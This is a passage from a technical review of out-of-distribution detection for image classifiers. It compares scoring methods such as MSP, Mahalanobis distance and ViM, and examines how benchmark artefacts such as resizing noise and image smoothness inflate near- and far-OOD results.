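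*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy, the standard training objective, with three alternatives that organize classes by distance or ranking. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROCs on both near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. Each objective came with its own scoring rule, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of training, but it gives no reason to expect that replacing cross-entropy would generally improve detection.

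Some papers no longer report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, so readers can't track the gap. Park and colleagues report one average over all the OOD datasets for each ID dataset. On ImageNet-1K, this average is 88.7% for ASH, and far-OOD has more weight in it because three of the five datasets are far-OOD. A detector with 85% on near-OOD and 91.2% on far-OOD would have the same average, but its gap would be about 6 points instead of ASH's 17.6. Park and colleagues' best method improves the average over all four ID datasets by 1.63 points, but readers can't tell from this figure how much of the improvement is on near-OOD.

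These results therefore give no clear sign that the gap has narrowed for classifiers trained only on ID data. It may narrow in future simply because far-OOD scores have little room left to rise. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE and ASH already score above the estimated contamination limit of about 95%.

### What the scores mean in use

A false positive rate better reflects what a user would experience. In OpenOOD v1.5, FPR@95 is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. Denipitiyage and colleagues also work within OpenOOD, but they swap the roles of ID and OOD images in the definition.

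In OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results, when ASH is set to catch 95% of unknown images, it also rejects 63.3% of known images in the near-OOD test and 19.5% in the far-OOD test. A classifier that refused to answer for nearly two thirds of known images would be of little use.

A user is more likely to fix the share of known images that the detector accepts, and then ask how many unknown images it also accepts. The OpenOOD figures give this number only if the ID and OOD score distributions are mirror images, because then it makes no difference which class is positive. A detector that accepts 95% of known images would then accept about 633 of every 1,000 near-OOD images and 195 of every 1,000 far-OOD images. Real distributions are not exact mirror images, so these numbers are rough. Estimates from ASH's AUROCs, assuming two bell curves of equal width, are similar, at about 710 and 215.

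Suppose this detector receives 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show unknown objects. It accepts 855 of the 900 known images and mistakenly rejects the other 45. If the unknown images resemble those in the near-OOD group, it catches only about 37 of them, so more than half of its 82 rejections are mistakes. If they resemble those in the far-OOD group, it catches about 80, and just over a third of its rejections are mistakes.

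## Why does a detector's rank change between near and far sets?

A detector can rank high on near-OOD images and low on far-OOD ones, or vice versa. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that MSP beats ViM on the near-OOD group (76.0% against 72.1% AUROC) but trails it on the far-OOD group (85.2% against 92.7%). They applied both scores to the same network and the same images, so the change in rank must come from what the scores measure.

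### What each score responds to

Most post-hoc detectors start from the activations of the network's last hidden layer, called the feature vector, which contains 512 numbers in a ResNet-18. The classifier's final layer turns this vector into one logit per class.

MSP and the energy score use only the logits. Both can flag an input when the evidence for every class is weak, and MSP can also flag one when two classes have similarly high logits. Neither score changes if the features change but the logits stay the same. A CIFAR-100 classifier turns 512 features into 100 logits, so the feature vector can move in at least 412 independent directions without changing any logit. A photograph of a texture could lie far from every training image in one of these directions and still get a high MSP.

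Distance-based detectors, such as KNN and Mahalanobis distance, compare an image's features with those of the training images. They use all 512 feature directions, including those that the logits ignore. But they also count variation unrelated to class, so a familiar object in an unusual setting can seem as distant as a new one.

ViM combines the two approaches. It treats the directions in which the training features vary most as the space that ID data occupy. For a new image, it measures the residual, which is the part of the feature vector outside this space. It then rescales the residual to the typical size of a logit and adds it as the logit of an extra "OOD" class. The score is the softmax probability of that class.

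Suppose the features have three coordinates and the third is always close to zero in training. An image at (3, 0, 5) has a residual of 5, even if the classifier is confident about it. An unfamiliar image at (0, 0, 0) has no residual, so ViM can detect it only through the ordinary logits. Near-OOD images may more often resemble the second image, because they contain mostly the same kinds of parts as ID images. That would explain why ViM does so much better on far-OOD than on near-OOD.

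Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built two toy datasets that take these differences to an extreme. Each has two ID classes of points on a plane, and both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier label every ID test point correctly. The OOD points lie in different places:

| Position of the OOD points | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of distance to the nearest training point |
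|---|---|---|
| Far from all ID points and from the boundary between the classes | 0% | 100% |
| Close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points | 100% | 32.5% |

A linear classifier becomes more confident the farther a point is from the boundary, so in the first dataset it is more confident about the OOD points than about any ID point. In the second, the OOD points are near the boundary, where the classifier's confidence is low, but the stray ID points cause them to get distance scores similar to those of ID points. The first dataset resembles far-OOD detection and the second near-OOD detection. Tajwar and colleagues designed both datasets to produce these failures, so we can't infer from them how often real features are arranged in either way.

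### Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance

Let z be an image's feature vector, μₖ the average feature vector of class k, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around their class averages. All classes share one Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class k is:

MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The Σ⁻¹ term makes a deviation count for less in directions where the features normally vary more. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class, and a large distance indicates OOD data.

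Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that this score works well on far-OOD data but often fails on near-OOD data. Their relative version fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

Here MD₀ uses the overall average and the overall covariance. The detector again takes the smallest value over the classes.

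An example with two features shows what the subtraction does. Suppose two equally common ID classes are centred at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall average is (0, 0). The overall variance is 1 in the second direction and 10 in the first, where the separation of the classes adds 3² = 9 to the variance within them. For a point (a, b), MD₀ is therefore a²/10 + b². The last column gives the MSP of an ideal classifier for these two classes.

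| Point | Role | Plain distance (squared) | MD₀ | Relative distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Typical ID | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | almost 100% |
| (3, 3) | Unusual ID | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 | almost 100% |
| (0, 0) | Near-OOD | 9 | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| (3, 10) | Far-OOD | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 | almost 100% |

The plain distance gives the unusual ID point and the near-OOD point the same score of 9, so no threshold can separate them. The relative distance separates them because it subtracts the distance to the data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. The ID point is unusual only in the second direction, where the two classes don't differ, so this deviation adds 9 to both distances and cancels. The near-OOD point lies midway between the classes, where it is typical of the data as a whole but not of either class, so it keeps its score of 9.

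The same cancellation gives the far-OOD point the same relative distance as a typical ID point, even though it is ten standard deviations from the nearest class average. The correction that helps with near-OOD data can therefore make a detector miss far-OOD data.

In this example, MSP also flags only the near-OOD point, because it is related to the relative distance. Ren and colleagues point out that the relative distance is equivalent to a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the best class's Gaussian and the overall Gaussian fit the features. If we replaced the overall Gaussian with an equal mixture of the class Gaussians, the ratio would be the number of classes multiplied by the probability of the best class, which MSP estimates. The two scores differ for points beyond a class, such as (10, 0). MSP is even closer to 100% there, but the relative distance is 49 − 10 = 39, a clear sign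 of OOD data.

### What the toy case leaves out

A real network has hundreds of features, and irrelevant variation adds up across them. Ren and colleagues simulated this with 1,024 features. Two ID classes differ only in the first feature, where their averages are −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The OOD points are at −3 and 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds about 64 to their squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45, and this random variation hides much of the difference. The plain distance had an AUROC of 83%, while the relative distance, which removes most of the irrelevant variation, reached 100%.

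They found a similar pattern in a real network with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset. The OOD images were clearly more distant in the 120 directions where the features varied most, but not in the rest. Subtracting MD₀ raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. Keeping only the most variable directions worked almost as well, peaking at 79.7% with 76 directions, but this method requires choosing how many to keep. MD₀ alone scored 52.9%, barely better than chance, so CIFAR-10 images look quite typical of CIFAR-100 when classes are ignored.

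If the toy case told the whole story, the relative distance should do worse than the plain one on far-OOD data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it did better on both groups:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.2% | 82.9% |
| Improvement | 21.5 points | 13.5 points |

The toy case has only one irrelevant direction, so the plain distance detects the far-OOD point easily. With hundreds of such directions, the plain distance is unreliable for far-OOD images too, and the benefit of removing the noise may outweigh the loss of information. The toy far-OOD point also matches a class's first coordinate exactly. A real far-OOD image will often lack the features of any class, like a point at (0, 10). That point's relative distance is 109 − 100 = 9, the same as the near-OOD point's, so the detector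 would still flag it.

The toy case better predicts how the relative distance compares with other scores. In Zhang and colleagues' results for four ID datasets, the relative distance is within about two points of MSP in seven of the eight near-OOD and far-OOD averages, as we would expect if the two measure similar things. The exception is far-OOD on CIFAR-100, where the relative distance is five points ahead. On ImageNet-1K, it beats ViM by five points on near-OOD and trails it by six on far-OOD, so the order changes as it does with MSP.

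How much the correction helps also depends on the network. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection, again with CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Before any training on CIFAR-100, the relative distance scored 79.9% and the plain distance 67.2%. After they fine-tuned the network to classify CIFAR-100, the plain distance scored slightly higher, at 94.4% against 93.1%. They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

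Later work has tried to repair the plain distance in other ways:

- Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace its uneven results to feature vectors whose lengths vary too much to fit the Gaussian model. Rescaling every vector to the same length improved detection consistently across 44 models.
- *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead. On OpenOOD's near-OOD tests for CIFAR, this raised the average AUROC of the plain distance from 68.8% to 79.8%. It also improved the relative version.
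- *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the rescaled distance and uses the variance of an image's distances to all the classes, as well as the smallest one. In the toy case, the near-OOD point is equally far from both classes, at 9 and 9, while the unusual ID point's distances are 9 and 45. The variance separates the two, although it would not reveal the far-OOD point, whose distances of 100 and 136 differ by just as much as the ID point's.

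### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network instead of the score. Researchers train the classifier on labelled ID images together with a set of auxiliary OOD images, and teach it to be unsure about the latter. For an ID image x with label y, an auxiliary image x′ and K classes, the loss is:

L = −log p_y(x) − λ · (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability for x′, or 1% each on CIFAR-100. The constant λ sets the second term's weight. After training, MSP should be low for the auxiliary images and, ideally, for other unfamiliar images.

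On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure scored 88.3% on near-OOD but only 81.4% on far-OOD because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, its auxiliary images resemble Tiny ImageNet but not the far-OOD test sets. Its far-OOD score was still 3.7 points higher than that of MSP on an ordinary network, but this gain was less than half the gain on near-OOD. On ImageNet-200, where the auxiliary images come from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes, outlier exposure was 1.5 points better than MSP on near-OOD and 1.1 points worse on far-OOD.

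Training with outlier images does not guarantee better detection. MCD, which trains two output layers to disagree about the auxiliary images, scored 77.1% on near-OOD and 74.7% on far-OOD with CIFAR-100, below MSP on both. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether outliers less similar to the test images can still be useful.

### What class labels contribute

Mahalanobis distance needs class labels to calculate the class averages, and MSP needs them to train the classifier. Detectors that don't use labels tend to do much better on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data.

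*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates the reason with cats. If the ID classes are Ragdoll and Sphynx, a network trained without labels may give a Scottish Fold much the same features as the ID cats. Training with labels pushes the two ID breeds apart, which can also separate the Scottish Fold from both. A dog may be easy to separate even without labels.

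They make this precise by treating images as points in a network of connections, where a strong connection means that two images are similar. Labels add connections between images of the same class. From the connections, they derive the features a network would learn, and then ask how well a straight boundary could separate ID from OOD features. Let a be the overall strength of the connections between OOD and ID images, b the strength of those among N ID images without labels, and q the strength of those between ID images and the labelled classes. In simplified form, the benefit of labels is at least proportional to:

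[1 + a²(2N² − b²)] q²

Since b² is always below 2N², the expression grows with a. Labels should therefore help most in the near-OOD case, where OOD images are strongly connected to ID images. However, the result compares only upper limits on the two errors, so the errors themselves may not follow the same pattern.

Du and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 twice, with and without labels, using closely related objectives. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features to separate ID from OOD images. When they trained the classifier on images from the same OOD dataset they tested on, labels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD dataset, from 85.9% to 89.0%. Labels made almost no difference on the five far-OOD datasets, but the AUROC there was above 99% even without them, which left little room for improvement.

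Their second test is more informative because they trained the linear classifier on 300,000 unrelated images, none of them from the OOD datasets. Labels improved the AUROC by 12.3 points on near-OOD and by an average of 6.1 points on far-OOD. This agrees with the theory, but the test included only one near-OOD dataset, and the AUROC on it was still only 67.7% with labels.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that without labels, failure is sometimes guaranteed. Their argument, which they call label blindness, has four steps:

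1. Suppose an image contains two independent kinds of information, such as whose face it shows and what expression the face has.
2. A network trains on a task that needs only one of them. For instance, it may learn to match altered copies of the same photograph, which it can do from the identity of the face alone.
3. If the network keeps only the information its task requires, its features contain nothing about expressions.
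4. A detector that uses these features then can't tell a new expression from a familiar one, whichever expressions are the ID classes.

Real networks don't discard unneeded information so completely, and two properties of an image are seldom fully independent. Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to extend the argument to these cases. The inequality gives a minimum error rate for guessing a label from the features, and this minimum rises as the features contain less information about the label.

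To test this, they use what they call adjacent OOD detection. They choose a quarter of a dataset's classes at random as OOD, train on the rest, and repeat this with three different splits. Open-set recognition has long split datasets this way, though they describe the task as new. Their choice of datasets is more distinctive, because the classes in each look very similar: seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food. The table gives AUROCs. SimCLR trains a network without labels by matching altered copies of the same image.

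| Training and score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, MSP | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |

On faces and cars, the detectors without labels are close to chance. The Mahalanobis detector here has no class averages, so it measures the distance to the centre of all the training data, much like Ren and colleagues' MD₀. When CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 supplies the OOD images instead, the same SimCLR network with the nearest-neighbour score reaches 98% to 99.8% on all three datasets. If it were tested only on far-OOD data, it would seem to work almost perfectly.

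This failure doesn't occur on every dataset. When Yang, Yu and Desell split CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector reached 77.6% without labels, compared with 85.3% for MSP with them. They think this is because CIFAR-10's classes look less alike and SimCLR happens to learn features that distinguish them. Their comparison changes both the score and the training, so it isolates the effect of labels less cleanly than Du and colleagues' experiment does. Labels don't solve the problem, since MSP still had an FPR@95 of 81% to 89% on faces, cars and food. A classifier learns what distinguishes its own classes, and a new class may differ from them in some other way.

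### Rankings across dataset pairs

Since each score responds to different things, a detector's rank should depend on the choice of dataset pairs. Tajwar and colleagues checked this with 16 pairs, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets. They trained every network the same way and used no OOD images for tuning. They then repeated the experiment with only the first 10% of each class's training images. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs one detector had a higher AUROC than another. Their own detector, pairwise OOD detection (POD), uses the average squared distance to 20 training images from each class.

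| Comparison | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD beats Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

No detector beats another on all 16 pairs, and Mahalanobis distance loses most of its advantage when training data is scarce. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this loss to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. With 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, but a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. POD, which doesn't use a covariance matrix, overtakes Mahalanobis distance in the smaller test.

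Tuning on OOD images did not produce a consistent winner either. When Tajwar and colleagues allowed such tuning, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 11 dataset pairs with all the training images, but on only six with a tenth of them. They conclude that OOD detection may be too broad a problem for any one method, and recommend more specific settings in which methods might behave consistently.

The mix of pairs also affects these counts. Eleven of the 16 combine digits with photographs, or CIFAR's objects with faces or scenes, so they would probably count as far-OOD under OpenOOD's rule for CIFAR. Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but it trails MSP by more than 21 points on OpenOOD's near-OOD group for CIFAR-100.

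## Does a high far-OOD score show that a detector recognises new classes?

A high far-OOD score alone doesn't show that a detector recognises new classes, because far-OOD images usually differ from the ID images in appearance as well as class. A detector can reject them based on either difference.

Suppose a classifier recognises animals in colour photographs, and the far-OOD dataset consists of pencil drawings of tools. A detector that rejects every image without colour would have an AUROC of 100%. To find out what it responds to, we would have to vary class and appearance separately, as Mukhoti and colleagues do in their grid:

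| | Animals (ID classes) | Tools (new classes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Colour photographs** | Accepts, correctly | Accepts, wrongly |
| **Pencil drawings** | Rejects, wrongly | Rejects, correctly |

The far-OOD test includes only animal photographs and tool drawings, and the detector labels both correctly. Its mistakes on tool photographs and animal drawings show that it does not use class at all.

### Resizing artefacts

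A detector can separate some OOD datasets from CIFAR-10 without using a neural network. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found this for the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images that Liang and colleagues had released. A faulty resizing operation had added noise to them. Tack and colleagues measured the noise with a quantity called total variation, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

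TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

The detector compares an image's total variation with the average for the training images and flags the image as OOD if the difference is large in either direction. For example, in a row of pixels with values 10, 12, 11 and 13, the squared differences between neighbouring pixels give a total variation of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A noisy row with values 10, 16, 8 and 15 has a total variation of 149. If the training average is 10, the first row looks normal and the second does not.

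With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, this smoothness score had the following AUROCs:

| OOD dataset | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized version | 95.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, original resized version | 90.5% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
| LSUN, rebuilt | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, rebuilt | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

Tack and colleagues rebuilt the two datasets with a standard resizing function. They took 1,000 images from each of LSUN's ten classes, and 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet after removing four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. The smoothness score is close to chance on both rebuilt datasets.

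They then tested real detectors on the old and new versions. Rotation prediction trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated. CSI, their own method, also uses rotated copies, but trains the network to separate them from the original image. Neither method uses class labels here, while MSP uses an ordinary classifier.

| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, rebuilt | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, rebuilt |
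|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| MSP | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |

All three scores fell, but MSP's fell least. Rotation prediction scored two points higher than MSP on the original ImageNet images but four points lower on the rebuilt ones. Someone choosing between the two based on the original images would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was better.

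The rebuilt datasets also contain different photographs, so the resizing may not explain the whole fall in scores. But scores on the ImageNet test fell even though removing overlapping classes should have made it easier. The resizing artefacts may also account for part of ODIN's large improvement over MSP on resized images in Liang and colleagues' tests, but they can't explain its similar improvement on cropped images.

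SVHN has no such fault, but the smoothness score still reaches 85.9% on it, less than three points below the 88.6% that MSP reached with Tack and colleagues' ordinary classifier. A detector could therefore get nearly the same result on SVHN without any information about classes, so a score in the high 80s is weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes. The comparison doesn't show that MSP itself responds to smoothness.

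### Why generative models prefer house numbers

Smoothness can also cause a detector to accept OOD images. A generative model learns the distribution of its training images, p(x), and gives each new image a likelihood. A detector can then reject images with low likelihood, but *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this can fail badly.

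Glow, a generative model, was trained on CIFAR-10 and then used to measure the likelihood of images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits, while SVHN images, which show house numbers, averaged 2.39. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigns a typical SVHN image about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

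Nalisnick and colleagues trace the problem to the averages and variances of the two datasets, together with the shape of the learned distribution. A simpler model shows how variance matters. Suppose the model treats every pixel value as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Ignoring a constant, the log-likelihood of a value x is −x²/2:

| Images, all with mean 0 | Average log-likelihood per value |
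|---|---|
| Variance 1, like the training data | −0.5 |
| Variance 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Every value exactly 0 | 0 |

The blank image is the most likely image, although the model would almost never generate it. SVHN has a similar average to CIFAR-10 but a lower variance, so its images fall in the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows* (2019) reports a similar result for handwritten digits, where an image of all zeros received a very high likelihood.

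Smooth images are also easy to predict, because each pixel resembles its neighbours. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes a correction for this from earlier work, called input complexity, which compares the number of bits an image needs under the model with the number a general-purpose compression program needs. A house number needs few bits under both, so its high likelihood is weak evidence that it resembles the training data. A CIFAR-10 image needs fewer bits under the model than its compressed size would suggest, because the model has learned what such images look like.

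Tack and colleagues collected published AUROCs for likelihood with and without this correction. PixelCNN++ is a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

| Score, with CIFAR-10 as ID | SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 8.3% | 58.2% |
| Glow, corrected | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood | 8.3% | 52.6% |
| PixelCNN++, corrected | 92.9% | 53.5% |

With PixelCNN++, the correction raises the AUROC on SVHN by almost 85 points but leaves CIFAR-100 close to chance. A paper that reported only the SVHN result would seem to have solved the problem. With Glow, the correction raises the AUROC on both datasets, so it can help with near-OOD data too.

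An AUROC of 8.3% also means that the likelihood separates the two datasets well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give 91.7% on SVHN, slightly more than the 91.2% that Tack and colleagues list for likelihood ratios, another way to correct the score. The reversed score would fail on OOD images rougher than CIFAR-10, and it would still contain no information about whether a class is new.

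### Ahmed and Courville's case for testing within one dataset

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue that benchmarks built from different datasets often reward the wrong behaviour. We usually want a classifier to keep working when the camera or image compression changes, and to flag new kinds of object. These benchmarks reward a detector for flagging a change of camera, which most users would consider a fault.

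They add that the task determines which changes matter. A system that classifies scenes should perhaps flag a bed in the middle of a kitchen as unusual, but a system that recognises objects should still label it "bed". If the kitchen lowered the object recogniser's confidence, the recogniser would be relying on the background.

To show how little some benchmarks require, they built a detector that models only the distribution of pixel values in each colour channel, using three Gaussians. They measured average precision, where precision is the share of flagged images that are really OOD, averaged as the detector lowers its threshold to catch more of them. Unlike AUROC, its chance level is the share of OOD images in the test. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the pixel model scored:

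| OOD images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN | 99.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class (average of ten tests) | 11.2% |

Chance is about 50% in the first five rows if the test uses the full datasets, but about 10% in the last row. The pixel model is therefore nearly perfect on four of the standard tests and barely better than chance on new classes from the same dataset. The poor result on cropped LSUN has the same cause as the problem with SVHN. Many crops show patches of uniform colour, to which the model assigns high likelihood. Counting edges instead gives about 87.5%.

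Ahmed and Courville recommend removing most of these cues by splitting one dataset, as open-set researchers do, but holding out a single class at a time and repeating the test for every class. For harder tests, they chose five groups of similar ImageNet classes, including one of spiders and one of hound dogs. These tests resemble uses such as wildlife monitoring, where an unfamiliar species may differ only slightly from the known ones.

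The detectors did poorly:

| Dataset | Chance | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| Fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |
| Hound dogs | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Colubrid snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |

Scores vary widely depending on which class is left out of training, and averages don't show this. On CIFAR-10, MSP had an average precision of 49% when deer were left out but only 14% when automobiles were, probably because the classifier had learned to recognise trucks.

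Ahmed and Courville also trained the CIFAR-10 classifiers to predict how far an image had been rotated, which should help them learn an object's overall shape. This raised MSP's average precision from 34.9% to 40.2% on CIFAR-10, but by less than a percentage point on hound dogs. Tajwar and colleagues object that the study compares only MSP and ODIN, too few detectors to show whether rankings stay the same across datasets.

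### Full-spectrum detection

Holding out a class keeps the appearance similar and changes the class. Full-spectrum detection tests the opposite case by adding images of ID classes with an unfamiliar appearance, which the detector must accept. Zhang and colleagues use three sources of such images for ImageNet-1K:

- ImageNet-C contains photographs with artificial damage, such as blur and noise. They sample 10,000 images from 15 types of damage at five levels of severity.
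- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images in other styles, such as drawings and sculptures.
- ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs, which other researchers collected by imitating the original procedure.

They add these to the 45,000 ordinary test images on the ID side and leave the OOD datasets unchanged. The table compares MSP with two other detectors. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

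| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

MSP does worse on the added images than the combined figures suggest. Its full-spectrum AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the ordinary and added ID images, weighted by the number of images in each group. The added images make up 50,000 of the 95,000, so MSP's AUROC on them alone must be about 47% for near-OOD and 61% for far-OOD. In the near-OOD case, a photograph of a new object is therefore slightly more likely to pass as ID than a drawing or damaged photograph of a known one.

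Most detectors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison lose more than ten points on near-OOD. Huang and Li's MOS detector, which sorts the ID classes into broader groups, loses the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best full-spectrum near-OOD result in the comparison is 69.7%, which SHE reaches when the network is trained with AugMix.

However, some of the rejections that count as mistakes may be useful. The classifier's accuracy is 76.2% on the ordinary images but 54.4% on the full ID side, which implies about 35% on the added images, so rejecting one of these often prevents a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that a person would not call a blurry dog something new, and that rejecting such images wastes the classifier's ability to recognise some of them. Their test measures whether a detector recognises familiar classes, not whether it prevents errors.

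In a more recent paper, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of severe damage to both ID and OOD images. They reasoned that fog affects every object in front of a car's camera, known or unknown. Detectors that compare images with statistics of the clean training data, such as Mahalanobis distance and KNN, fell to an AUROC of about 50% on ImageNet.

Lee and colleagues' method, DART, adapts during use. It divides each batch of test images into probable ID and OOD images, calculates the average features of each group, and scores new images by which average they are closer to. On damaged ImageNet and Textures images, it improved the AUROC by 15.3 points over established detectors. The network's features therefore still separate the two datasets when both are damaged. The separation need not be by class, because a blurred texture still looks different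 from a blurred object. Also, half of every batch in the main tests was OOD, which makes the OOD group much easier to find than if new objects were rare.

Another approach is to remove irrelevant details before detection. In *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023), Kaur, Ji and colleagues extract information about an image's content and run the detector on that. They report fewer false alarms on MNIST and on COCO's everyday scenes, and better detection of OOD images that share misleading features with the training data.

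### ImageNet-OOD

If newer detectors mainly respond to appearance, their advantage should shrink when the ID and OOD images come from the same source. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a dataset to test this. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, and they selected them in four steps:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every class above or below one of them in WordNet.
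2. They removed all living things, because WordNet misses many relationships between them. For example, it doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore".
3. They removed classes that belong to the same broad category as an ID class. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and then it is unclear whether a cat is new.
4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the ID classes, and another six removing mislabelled images.

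They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The first two columns below use ordinary ImageNet-1K images as the ID data. The last column uses ImageNet-R images instead, so the detector should accept a drawing of a known object and reject a photograph of a new one. Max-Logit uses the largest logit as its score, and ASH-B is a version of ASH.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with ImageNet-R as ID |
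|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the nine detectors beats MSP by 0.9 points. In the last column, every detector is below 50%, and the newer ones are worse than MSP. This weakness may not extend to all newer detectors, because GradNorm and SHE, which Yang and colleagues did not test, lost less than MSP in Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum tests.

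OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD contain different classes, so comparing them doesn't completely isolate the effect of appearance. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared images that were similarly far from their closest match in ImageNet-1K. They measured this distance with a network trained without labels on a separate photograph collection. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging ImageNet-R images, whose classes are familiar, than ImageNet-OOD images, whose classes are new.

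Another check ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no ID classes, so a detector should perform at chance, and on ImageNet-OOD the detectors did. But they consistently flagged blurry ImageNet images as OOD and tended to accept noisy ones as ID, so some of their response to blur and noise doesn't depend on training.

The second and third steps in building ImageNet-OOD remove everything closely related to an ID class. The remaining images look like ImageNet photographs but belong to classes quite different in meaning from any ID class, so the results don't show whether newer detectors are better at recognising an unfamiliar breed of dog as new.

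### When a user wants to reject strange images

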